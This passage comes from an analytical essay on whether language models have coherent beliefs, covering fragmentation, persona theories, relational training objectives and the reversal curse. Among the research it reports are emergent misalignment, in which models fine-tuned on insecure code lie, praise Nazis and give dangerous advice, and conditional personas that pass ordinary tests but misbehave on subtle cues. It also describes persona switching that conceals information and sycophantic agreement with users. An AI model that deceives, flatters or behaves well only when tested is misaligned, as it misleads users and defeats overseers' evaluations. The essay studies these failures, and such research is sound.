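This does not yet show that a model is inconsistent, since it might have a stable but slightly wrong idea of a slant rhyme. To separate the two possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. If a model had a stable misconception, its answer would always match the original request.

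Another test started from benchmark questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions for each, answered them and graded its own answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers, which it was supposed to reject. The table shows how often each model graded an answer as wrong when it had meant to write a correct one, or the reverse. These figures are half the published scores, so guessing would give 50%.

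| Model | Own examples | Own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | 10% | 41% |
| o1-mini | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. But a mismatch can also arise when a model has one correct idea and fails to apply it. In their opening example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that it doesn't rhyme. Its explanation and its later judgement are consistent, and only the word it chose is wrong. The taxi model made illegal turns for a similar reason, although its activations contained the right map. Only examining GPT-4o's activations could show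 which account is right in its case.

The two columns also rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst at judging their own examples but were among the best three at judging their own answers, while o3-mini had almost no mismatches on the first test but a third on the second. If both tests measured how fragmented a model is, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. The results probably depend heavily on the particular tasks, such as how hard it is to write a convincing wrong answer on purpose. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results can't be carried over to current ones. They do show that models of that period were often inconsistent about simple concepts, and that the rate of inconsistency varied far too much for this to be a fixed feature of language models.

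### Why a divided mind can be useful

Philosophers have described people in a similar way. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalls once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, yet Lewis didn't believe everything. He explains that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. When he put the fragments together, he changed his mind about the directions.

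Anna took an umbrella to work but left her washing outside. Separate mechanisms explain this better than contradictory beliefs do. If we say that she relies on the forecast when she packs her bag and on habit when she does the laundry, we can predict quite a lot of her behaviour.

Such a division saves effort. Any two of Lewis's three beliefs are compatible, so he could have found the conflict only by considering all three together. Someone with 1,000 beliefs would have 166,167,000 sets of three to check. A thinker with limited time does better to consider only the few beliefs that seem relevant and accept that they will miss some conflicts.

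Andy Egan, in "Seeing and Believing" (2008), argues that fragmentation could be useful even without such limits. People form some beliefs automatically, such as those from sight, and some of these are false. In a perfectly unified mind, a false belief would immediately affect everything it was relevant to. Fragmentation can contain its effects until the person has a chance to correct it, though the correction may not spread to other fragments either.

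Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo add, in "Fragmentation and Information Access", that to predict what people will do, an observer has to know what information they have and also which purposes it is available for. Many English speakers can't think of a word that ends in "mt", but immediately agree that "dreamt" does, so the information is available to them for the second task but not the first. Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind by something like a table that lists the information available in each circumstance.

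A table like this would suit the small models that can add but can't check sums. Separate mechanisms don't by themselves justify Batson's conclusion, because Lewis had beliefs about Nassau Street even while they were fragmented, and it made sense to ask what he thought. Whether the same is true of a language model depends on more than how many mechanisms it has.

### When several mechanisms form one account

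The main reply to Batson is that several mechanisms can still form one account. This requires a further regularity in when each one operates, and it requires their content to be consistent where they overlap.

A simple regularity can explain answers that seem contradictory. A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude Haiku 3.5 that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without that instruction, it correctly answered 3√3. The two replies are consistent once the instruction is taken into account, because the model takes on a persona, a character with its own apparent beliefs, which determines the answer it gives. The researchers also proposed that a specific part of the network contributes to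 this behaviour.

The more often two mechanisms disagree, the more it matters whether a simple rule determines which one operates. Suppose that both can answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions, and that an observer has a short description of each mechanism. Where they agree, the observer can predict the answer without knowing which one will operate. If they disagree on 20 questions and nothing indicates which will operate, the observer needs up to 20 extra bits, one for each question, which is a minor addition. If they disagree on all 1,000, the observer needs up to 1,000 extra bits, as many as a plain list of the answers would take. A short rule, such as "the second mechanism handles questions in French", would remove the need for nearly all of those bits.

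So a rule can make a model predictable even if its mechanisms never agree. Bertolazzi and colleagues came close to finding one. Their models calculate in the higher layers and check for matching digits in lower ones, and this short description predicts both their correct sums and their mistakes in marking. That might be enough for a developer. But the description doesn't attribute a single belief about 5 + 8 to the models, and it would not satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion. Someone who wants to know what the model believes, as well as what it will do, also needs its mechanisms to agree on content.

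Batson could accept all this and still doubt that such rules exist for most of what a large model does. Even where they exist, they wouldn't give the model the kind of unified self people have in mind when they ask what Claude "really" thinks.

### What would show that there is no such rule

A rule might explain contradictory answers, so they can't settle this alone. A stronger test would begin with two mechanisms that give conflicting information about the same thing. Researchers would confirm by intervention that each affects the output, then record which one prevails across many contexts. They would look for a rule in part of this data and test it on the rest. If no rule predicted the outcome better than always guessing the mechanism that prevails more often, that would be evidence for Batson's view.

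They would also have to rule out ordinary randomness. Language models usually choose each word at random, weighted by probability, so the same model can give different answers to the same question without switching mechanisms. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each answer would avoid this problem.

The search should include the activations as well as the prompts. In the taxi model, competition between signals caused the illegal turns, and this competition was not visible in the routes. Similar competition might determine which of two mechanisms prevails in a language model.

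Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every set of data, so even a thorough search could miss a switching rule. Researchers could learn more from a failed search if they first tested their method on a model built with a known switching rule. If the method found planted rules of moderate length but none in an ordinary model, any rule there would probably be longer or stranger than the planted ones, and might be of little use for predicting the model's behaviour.

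## The view that characters and conversations can be coherent even if the network is not

Claude Haiku 3.5 can find the square root of 27, but not when it answers as a preschool student. If one network can produce such different characters, perhaps only the characters need to be coherent. Readers expect each character in a novel to make sense, even if the characters disagree with one another. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes a language model as a simulator that generates many characters, and recommends treating a simple chatbot's "beliefs" as those of a character it plays.

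Supporters of this view can accept most of what Batson says about the network and still hold that beliefs belong to something. They disagree about whether that is a character, a conversation or some combination of the two.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a detailed version of this view and credits the basic idea to earlier writers. It starts with pre-training, in which a network learns to predict how documents continue. One example is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a network needs some model of what Linda knows and what David wants. The training documents contain many people, fictional characters and AI systems, so the network learns to simulate many personas.

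A network can work as a rough assistant even before post-training. Developers give it a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and it writes the Assistant's next lines. In post-training, they adjust the weights to make those lines more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues think the network still simulates a character after this, but with a more refined picture of who the Assistant is. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished product behaves.

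The theory makes predictions about further training. If developers train a network to give a certain output to a certain input, the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would respond that way. In the strictest version, which resembles Bayesian updating, each training example changes the odds that the Assistant is, say, malicious and not careful:

new odds = old odds × P(output | input, malicious) / P(output | input, careful)

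Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 99, and that malicious programmers add a security flaw to half of their programs, while careful ones do so by accident in 2% of theirs. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds by 25. The probability of malice rises from 1% to about 20% after one example, 86% after two and over 99% after three. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would have supplied it, so the odds would hardly change.

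These figures are invented, and real training is much more gradual. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong for the evidence. But the example shows why they expect a request for flawed code to make a difference. Researchers have used such requests, a method called inoculation prompting, to stop training on insecure code from making a model broadly harmful. Marks and colleagues compare the method to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches something very different from praising a child for bullying.

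The theory also fits some odder results. Researchers trained one network on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the network to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although this training had included no examples of it doing so. Another network, trained to use archaic names for birds, then gave the number of US states as 38, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

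### Where the theory may fail

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. In one experiment, they wrote a user's message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin landed heads and a task it dislikes if the coin landed tails. They stopped the message before the result and let the model continue it. The user is speaking here, so the Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect the coin, but the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the network typically showed no such preference.

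Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. On the "operating system" view, the network only runs a simulation and all goals belong to the characters, though some of the Assistant's traits may leak into other text. On the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature, the network has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. An intermediate possibility is a "router", a fairly simple mechanism that chooses which persona appears. Batson, who compared a language model to a book, sketched an example of how a router could pursue a goal that no persona has. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter, and they expect that much more post-training could make the theory less accurate.

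Contradictions within a single answer are also awkward for this view. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, its written reasoning confirmed that it does, but its answer first called this incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. People rarely do this with simple facts. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network expects the Assistant to say no to simple yes/no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and that this conflicts with its expectation that the Assistant is knowledgeable. They compare the network to an actor with inconsistent stage directions.

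This might be right, but it makes the theory hard to test. If researchers treat sensible answers as evidence of the character and contradictory ones as a poor performance of it, almost no contradiction could count against the theory. The theory would be more convincing if they could predict in advance which questions would produce conflicting expectations. The example also shows that looking for coherence only in the persona does not guarantee finding it.

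### Who or what holds the beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what users are talking to and describes it as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it had the belief, whether or not it really does. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes him as calling quasi-beliefs "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some. The concept lets people ask what holds a model's beliefs without first settling whether it has a mind.

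The most obvious candidate is the model's weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chalmers rejects this, partly because the weights don't change during a conversation and partly because the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The hardware is no better a candidate, because several servers may handle successive parts of one conversation and one server may handle many conversations at once.

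That leaves the instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computation happens. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which continues even if the company switches models partway through the conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance to the thread because attention heads carry information from one word to the next. After 100 pieces of text, Llama 3 70B makes its next prediction using 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of this information resembles an intention. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, a feature for the final word, "rabbit", was active before the model began the second line. If another model took over mid-line, it would receive the words but not these activations, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation involves two minds, one after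 the other.

They also introduce two candidates based on personas. On the instance-persona view, each stretch of a conversation with one persona is a separate mind. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms that produces a persona, wherever that persona appears. Chalmers uses the name "Aura" for the seemingly conscious characters that some users think they have awakened. Suppose a user grows attached to Aura, loses their account, starts again with the same model and coaxes Aura back. The user has recovered the same Aura on the model-persona view, but has created a new one on the instance-persona view.

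The choice of what holds the beliefs determines which conflicting answers count as contradictions. Imagine that two users, in separate conversations, tell the ordinary assistant about an election held after its training data ended. One credibly reports that Rivera won, and the other that Okafor did. When they later ask who won, the assistant gives each user the name that user reported. If the beliefs belong to the weights, one believer has contradicted itself, but if they belong to instances, there are two believers and each is consistent.

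In a single conversation, the assistant might say it isn't conscious and then, after a long discussion of its experiences, turn into Aura and say it is. This time the instance gives both answers, but each persona gives only one.

| What holds the beliefs | Two conversations, one persona | One conversation, two personas |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Conflict | Conflict |
| Instance | No conflict | Conflict |
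| Instance-persona | No conflict | No conflict |
| Model-persona | Conflict | No conflict |

Beckmann and Butlin don't think the first kind of conflict is very serious for the model-persona view. They compare it to a person believing different things at different times because of different experiences. The same reply helps someone who wants one account of the whole model, because "the assistant accepts credible news from its user" predicts both answers about the election. Conflicting answers are a problem for that account only if it can't explain why they differ. The instance-persona view avoids both conflicts, but it divides the system into the most believers, and a believer that lasts for only part of a conversation is the least useful for predicting the next conversation.

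### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence that personas have a real internal basis was found by accident. Jan Betley was fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) on insecure computer code for an unrelated experiment. When he asked the model about its own alignment, it said it was misaligned. Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and it began to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to Beckmann and Butlin, models trained on secure code gave no such answers.

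The training examples were all about code, so they are unlikely to have taught the model separate new bad habits for medicine, politics and history. If the model handled eight unrelated topics separately, and training on code was equally likely to make it better, worse or no different on each, the chance of it getting worse on all eight would be 1 in 3⁸, or 1 in 6,561. A shared cause would make this result unsurprising. But the calculation doesn't identify that cause, so it may not be a persona.

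Experiments on the activations give more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's features before and after this kind of training. The feature that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening it made the model misbehave more, and weakening it made the model misbehave less. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in the activations of other models that correspond to evil, flattery and making things up. They used these "persona vectors" to predict how fine-tuning would change a model's personality and to control the change.

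Which bad examples a model learns from also seems to matter little. Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on two narrow sets of harmful examples, one about medicine and one about extreme sports. Both sets shifted the activations in highly correlated directions. Changing this direction had the most effect in a narrow band of middle layers and almost none in late ones. Beckmann and Butlin take this to mean that a persona selects among abilities and responses the network already has, rather than altering answers after the network has formed them.

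This is close to what the latent-state reading requires, since one internal quantity helps to predict answers on many topics. There may also be few such quantities. Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters, from an analyst to a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. In Gemma 2 27B, whose activations have more than 4,000 dimensions, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters. It took eight directions to account for the same share in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. Beckmann and Butlin call this evidence promising but limited, because it comes from one study of fairly small models.

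### What changes when the persona changes

Two studies from 2026 suggest that a persona can change a model's underlying beliefs and preferences, not just how the model expresses them. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, this direction responded strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it responded strongly to the phishing email. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction representing whether a claim is true also depends on the persona.

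If this holds generally, a probe that classifies a statement as true may be detecting that the current character accepts it. That would partly satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion, since researchers could read truth from the same place each time, but it would not give them a single set of beliefs for the whole model.

Not every role has this effect. Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that playing historical figures left models' representations of truth largely intact, while emergent misalignment changed them more broadly. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish shallow roles from deeper personas. When the assistant is only playing Voldemort, the model still refuses harmful requests, but it stops refusing them when it takes on the character more deeply.

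This partly answers an objection in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, that a model's quasi-beliefs explain little if one instruction to play a villain can reverse them. If the model is only playing a role, its own quasi-beliefs may not have changed. Researchers would need to examine its activations to find out, since the villain's lines could be the same in either case.

### Personas that appear only in certain contexts

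Better training may not fully correct a bad persona, and ordinary tests may not reveal the misbehaviour that remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined several common remedies, including mixing harmful training examples with harmless ones, adding harmless training afterwards, and inoculation prompting. The resulting models could look well behaved in ordinary tests but still misbehave in contexts that resembled the harmful training, sometimes in worse ways than anything in the training examples.

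The remedies often removed the misbehaviour in ordinary contexts and made it less common in the others. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, but suggest that a model can learn what they call conditional personas, which appear in response to cues that seem insignificant.

This is compatible with the evidence for persona features, since the cue may work by activating the same feature, and the bad behaviour would then still have one internal cause. But it complicates the idea that training makes the Assistant's character better or worse everywhere. In the Bayesian example, the flawed programs raised the odds that the Assistant was malicious. A network can instead learn that the Assistant is malicious only in certain contexts, which fits the training examples equally well.

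### Which persona appears when

Separate personas, like separate mechanisms, form a single explanation of a model's behaviour only if there is a rule for when each one operates. Without that rule, knowing that Aura claims to be conscious and that the assistant doesn't is little help in predicting the model's next answer.

Personas could make the requirement trivial, because someone who found a contradiction could always attribute each answer to a different, perfectly coherent persona. Beckmann and Butlin guard against this by requiring more than a difference in behaviour. A persona must correspond to a region of the activations that the model tends to enter and does not easily leave, and it must coherently affect a wide range of topics. They see partial evidence for three such personas: the assistant, the evil persona and Aura.

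Some evidence also suggests that stored activations from a model's earlier replies help keep a persona in place. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which Aura had already appeared. They left the text unchanged but moved these activations towards the assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. On 12 further questions, scored from 0 for the assistant to 9 for Aura, the change lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1.

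These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a persona persists partly because the model retrieves it from its earlier replies. They don't show what first brings out a persona. In the conversation with Aura, the persona emerged gradually as the user kept asking about the model's experience. Conditional personas can depend on much less obvious cues.

A rare persona would barely affect how compact an account is. If a harmful persona appears at random in 1% of conversations, recording which ones takes only about 0.08 bits per conversation on average. But a developer who worries about rare failures needs to know the rule for when the persona appears, even if leaving it out barely lengthens the account.

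The switching between personas can also matter more than anything in the personas themselves. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is honest because he doesn't know what happened. Both characters are coherent and honest, but the system as a whole conceals information it could provide. Separate accounts of Alice and Bob would miss this, because the concealment comes from the router that switches between them.

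Requiring only the personas to be coherent therefore makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. A few well-defined personas and a reliable rule for when each appears would form one account of the whole model, even if the personas disagreed about everything. Training might also leave the assistant as the only persona a model can produce. Beckmann and Butlin point out that there would then be one mind per model, so the question of which persona appears would no longer arise. But given the results on conditional misalignment, a developer couldn't conclude from ordinary tests alone that training had achieved this.

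## Why ordinary training does not guarantee coherence

Ordinary training scores a language model's answers one at a time, so two answers can both score well and still contradict each other. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this causes several persistent failures of language models, such as flattering users and drawing only some of the logical consequences of a fact. They argue that training should also score related answers together.

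### Scoring answers one at a time

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect a dataset D of inputs x and desired outputs y. They then adjust the model's weights, θ, to maximise

Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability the model gives to output y after input x, and the sum runs over every pair in D. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own output ŷ and a reward function scores it. Training then maximises

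Σ E[Reward(x, ŷ)]

where E stands for the average over the outputs the model might write, and the sum runs over the inputs. These are both pointwise objectives. Each term in the sum concerns one input, and no term compares the answers to two inputs.

Pres and colleagues give the example of two users who ask a model about MSG, a flavour enhancer. One suggests that it is harmful, and the model agrees and advises against eating too much. The other suggests that it is safe, and the model agrees that it is "totally safe". Someone who read only one of these conversations might find nothing wrong, because the problem is that the model agreed with both users.

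Suppose one user suggests that MSG is harmful and another suggests that it is safe, and reviewers give an answer 1 point for agreeing with the user and 0.9 for politely correcting them. Agreeing with both users scores 2 points, while agreeing with one and correcting the other scores 1.9, so training favours the contradiction. Supervised training can have the same effect. If 90% of the training texts that suggest MSG is harmful go on to agree, and so do 90% of those that suggest it is safe, the model does best on the training objective when its probabilities match those frequencies. Even the best possible predictor of these texts would usually agree with both users, so more training on them would not remove the contradiction.

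A relational objective scores several outputs together:

E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

The function φ might be 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they are not. In the MSG example, let p be the probability that the model calls MSG safe when the user suggests it is safe, and q the probability that it calls MSG safe when the user suggests it is not. The two conversations are separate, so the answers conflict with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and the objective is minus that number. A model that always agrees with the user (p = 1, q = 0) scores −1, a model that picks an answer at random scores −0.5, and only a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.

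That answer could be the wrong one, and a model could also avoid contradiction by refusing to discuss MSG at all. Pres and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of objective, for example by adding λ times the relational score to the pointwise score, where λ sets how much consistency matters. With the reviewers' points above, agreeing with both users now scores 2 − λ, so correcting one of them scores higher when λ is more than 0.1.

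φ can be hard to write correctly. In another example, a model has learned that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and should therefore reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Pres and colleagues write a rule for this that requires the model to give opposite verdicts on any two statements that contradict each other. The rule works if the model has accepted one of the statements, but it fails in general because contradictory statements can both be false. It would penalise a model for correctly denying both that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that Melbourne is. Pres and colleagues argue that specifying such relations is still often easier than specifying consistent behaviour directly.

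### Why checking pairs is not enough

Suppose a model says that a parcel is at the depot or at the shop. Asked separately about each place, it says that the parcel isn't there. The three answers have the form "A or B", "not A" and "not B". As with Lewis's three beliefs about Nassau Street, any two can be true together, but all three can't, so a test that compared answers two at a time would miss the inconsistency.

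Twenty yes/no statements form only 190 pairs, but there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways for them to be true or false together. A contradiction can also involve any number of statements. Suppose a detective says that one of 19 suspects committed a crime, and then says of each suspect that he didn't do it. Those 20 statements can't all be true, but any 19 of them can, so even checking every set of 19 would miss the contradiction.

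The contradiction comes partly from the yes/no format. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of 19 suspects is guilty and thinks each is equally likely to be. The detective is then about 95% confident that each one is innocent, and those probabilities are coherent. But if a test only allows yes or no, the detective has to answer "no" for every suspect, which contradicts the fact that one of them is guilty. Tests of language models can create the same problem if they don't allow for degrees of confidence.

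The relational objective can score any number of outputs at once, so it could in principle penalise contradictions like these. But someone has to choose which sets of questions to score, and 20 statements form more than a million sets. The examples about MSG and Meiji each compare only two answers.

### The cost of checking everything

The general problem is to decide whether a set of sentences, built from basic statements with "and", "or" and "not", can all be true at once. This problem is NP-complete. It is quick to check whether a given combination of true and false for the basic statements makes every sentence true. But nobody knows a method that finds such a combination quickly in every case, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Each additional basic statement doubles the time it takes to try every combination.

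In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks beliefs for consistency by testing every combination of true and false. Even if it tested each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, it could not get through all the combinations for 138 independent beliefs in 20 billion years. Cherniak concluded that rationality can require people to remove some inconsistencies from their beliefs, but not all of them.

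Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt reached a similar result for coherence that comes in degrees. "Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction" (1998) describes a set of claims in which some pairs support each other and others conflict, with a weight for how strongly they do so. A reasoner accepts some claims and rejects the rest. It should accept or reject two claims together if they support each other, and accept exactly one of them if they conflict. The most coherent choice satisfies constraints with the greatest total weight. Suppose three rival explanations all conflict with one another, and the conflicts have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The reasoner must accept or reject at least two of the explanations together, so the best it can do is violate the constraint with weight 1 and satisfy a total weight of 5 out of 6.

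Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best division is also NP-complete in general. They described approximate methods, one of which always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible total. So a system could still find a fairly coherent set of beliefs, even though finding a perfectly coherent one is hard.

NP-completeness also does not mean that large models must contradict themselves, because it concerns the hardest cases. Engineers routinely check computer chips with programs that solve enormous problems of this type, which is possible because real problems tend to have structure that makes them easier. A model can also reduce the risk of contradiction by claiming less, and some systems never need to check their answers against one another.

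### Consistency by construction

A system could store whether each of 20 basic statements is true and work out its answer to every other question from those 20 values. It could answer "Is the first or the seventh true?" without having seen the question before. Its answers couldn't contradict one another, because they would all describe the same stored state.

A second system has learned the answers to the 20 basic questions and to 100 compound ones separately. If each compound answer has a 99% chance of being consistent with the basic answers, and errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are consistent is only about 37%. With 1,000 compound questions, it is about 0.004%. The system could do very well on a test that marks each answer separately and still be almost certain to contradict itself somewhere.

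Coherence is a structural property because it depends on where a system's answers come from as well as on how good each answer is. A perfectly accurate system would also be consistent, since true statements never contradict each other, but a very accurate system can still contradict itself. Pres and colleagues say that a model's factual predictions should rest on an "internally consistent, latent world state". Learning a new fact would then change that state and all the answers that depend on it.

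The first system avoids the computation needed for checking partly because it assigns a definite value to everything. If it left some values open and accepted only claims that followed from the rest, it might have to consider every way of filling the gaps, and the hard problem would return. The problem could also return during learning, because finding a state that fits many complicated clues is the same problem. Finding that state is much easier if the training data directly include most of the basic facts.

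A consistent state also helps only if every part of the system uses it correctly. The taxi model's illegal turns and the small models' mistakes in marking sums show how parts can fail to do so.

### How coherence might emerge anyway

The best reason to expect coherence from ordinary training is that predicting text is closely related to compressing it. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits are needed to record it. In the example above, the first system stores 20 bits and a general method for answering compound questions, while the second stores 120 bits. If there were 10,000 compound questions, the second would need 10,020 bits and the first would still need 20. A network with limited capacity therefore does better if it learns the underlying state. More varied training data increases the number of separate answers this state can replace.

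The taxi models support this argument, since training scored only their predictions of the next move and the most accurate one still developed a map. Pres and colleagues also accept that pointwise training at scale may produce consistency throughout a model's behaviour, but they think this mainly requires three conditions: the process that generated the data must have certain regularities, the model must be expressive enough to capture them, and the data must cover enough cases. They doubt that the last condition will hold, because developers have already used most of the easily obtained text and models still flatter users and contradict themselves.

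Larger scale could make special training for consistency obsolete, and the history of machine learning gives this view some support. Researchers have often tried to build useful structure into a network's design, for example so that certain changes to the input cannot affect the output. As Pres and colleagues acknowledge, this has often helped little compared with scale, and more general networks trained on more data have often replaced such designs.

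But compression favours one set of beliefs only if the data reflect one. People disagree about MSG, for example, so the shortest good description of what they write includes who says what. A network trained on their writing might learn several consistent characters rather than one consistent view. Large networks also have room for a lot of duplication, and training doesn't directly search for the shortest description. The network that learned to reproduce the Picbreeder skull drew it in a fractured way, even though a unified way existed.

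### The reversal curse

One failure seemed to show clearly that models don't read their answers off a single state. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models couldn't answer when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. There was a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

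A model trained with a pointwise objective can learn a fact in one direction without learning it in the other. Training on a sentence that gives Hawthorne's name before a book's title makes the title more likely after his name, but it doesn't score the probability of his name after the title. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer. After training only on forward facts, the weights that would store the reverse facts are zero, and the right name scores no higher than the wrong ones.

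The models might instead have failed to understand that "composed" and "was composed by" are inverses. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested both explanations in a controlled experiment and found that word order was the cause. When models saw facts in both orders during training, they were almost equally accurate in both directions.

More data alone may not provide enough examples in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute the problem to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few things come up constantly and most rarely do. Even trillions of words may mention an obscure fact in only one order. This is an example of the gap in coverage that Pres and colleagues describe. Golovneva and colleagues got much better results on reversed questions by also training models on text in reverse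 order, with names kept intact.

A model shouldn't reverse every statement, since "A poodle is a dog" doesn't imply that a dog is a poodle. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts only questions that use the proper inverse of a relation, so "A is the parent of B" becomes "B is the child of A".

Fixing the behaviour may not produce a single stored fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two methods of training a model to fill in hidden words. One uses a network that can see the words on both sides of the gap. The other uses an ordinary left-to-right model, but shows it a copy of the sentence with words hidden, then has it write out the full sentence. The training data included many facts in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible. The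 researchers then tested the models on facts they had seen only in the forward direction.

| Type of fact | Sees both sides | Left-to-right with hidden words | Either method, if the first name is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Standard training scored close to 0%. The last column shows that the models could recover the first name only if training had sometimes made them predict it from the rest of the sentence. The two methods used different pretrained models for the nonsense words and celebrities, so the table can't show which method is better.

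Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations at the point where a model produces its answer. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. With the left-to-right method, a probe couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. With the other method, the probe mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same subject. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

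This is suggestive but not conclusive. The models are about to produce different names in the two cases, so their activations might differ at that point even if both answers draw on one stored fact. The probe also detects only linear patterns, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. The largest model they tested has 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

The curse is also compatible with a single consistent store of facts. A printed phone book contains one set of facts, but it is much easier to find a number from a name than a name from a number. Similarly, the model that can't say who composed *Abyssal Melodies* hasn't contradicted itself. The fact is available for one purpose and not for another, like the word "dreamt" in Elga and Rayo's example. The curse is therefore better evidence of fragmentation than of conflicting beliefs.

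GPT-4's poor result on celebrities is now mainly of historical interest, and current models can't be assumed to do as badly. But the experiments from 2026 show that the problem remains when a model learns a fact in only one direction by ordinary training. The problem concerns facts stored in the weights, because models are much more flexible with facts given in the conversation.

### Whether capable systems need coherent aims

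Researchers also disagree about whether training gives AI systems coherent goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the view that advanced AI will tend to act consistently to make certain outcomes more likely. One argument for this view is that inconsistent preferences lead to losses. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) compared animals, people, organisations and machine learning models, and suggests instead that smarter entities tend to be less coherent.

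Sceptics in online discussions of AI risk argue that becoming more capable and becoming more coherent are separate processes. People become more capable by earning money, learning skills and making powerful friends, whereas becoming more coherent requires working out what they really want, which can take a lifetime and may not help them achieve anything. On this view, training gives both children and language models a disorganised set of habits, triggered by different situations, long before they can reflect on them.

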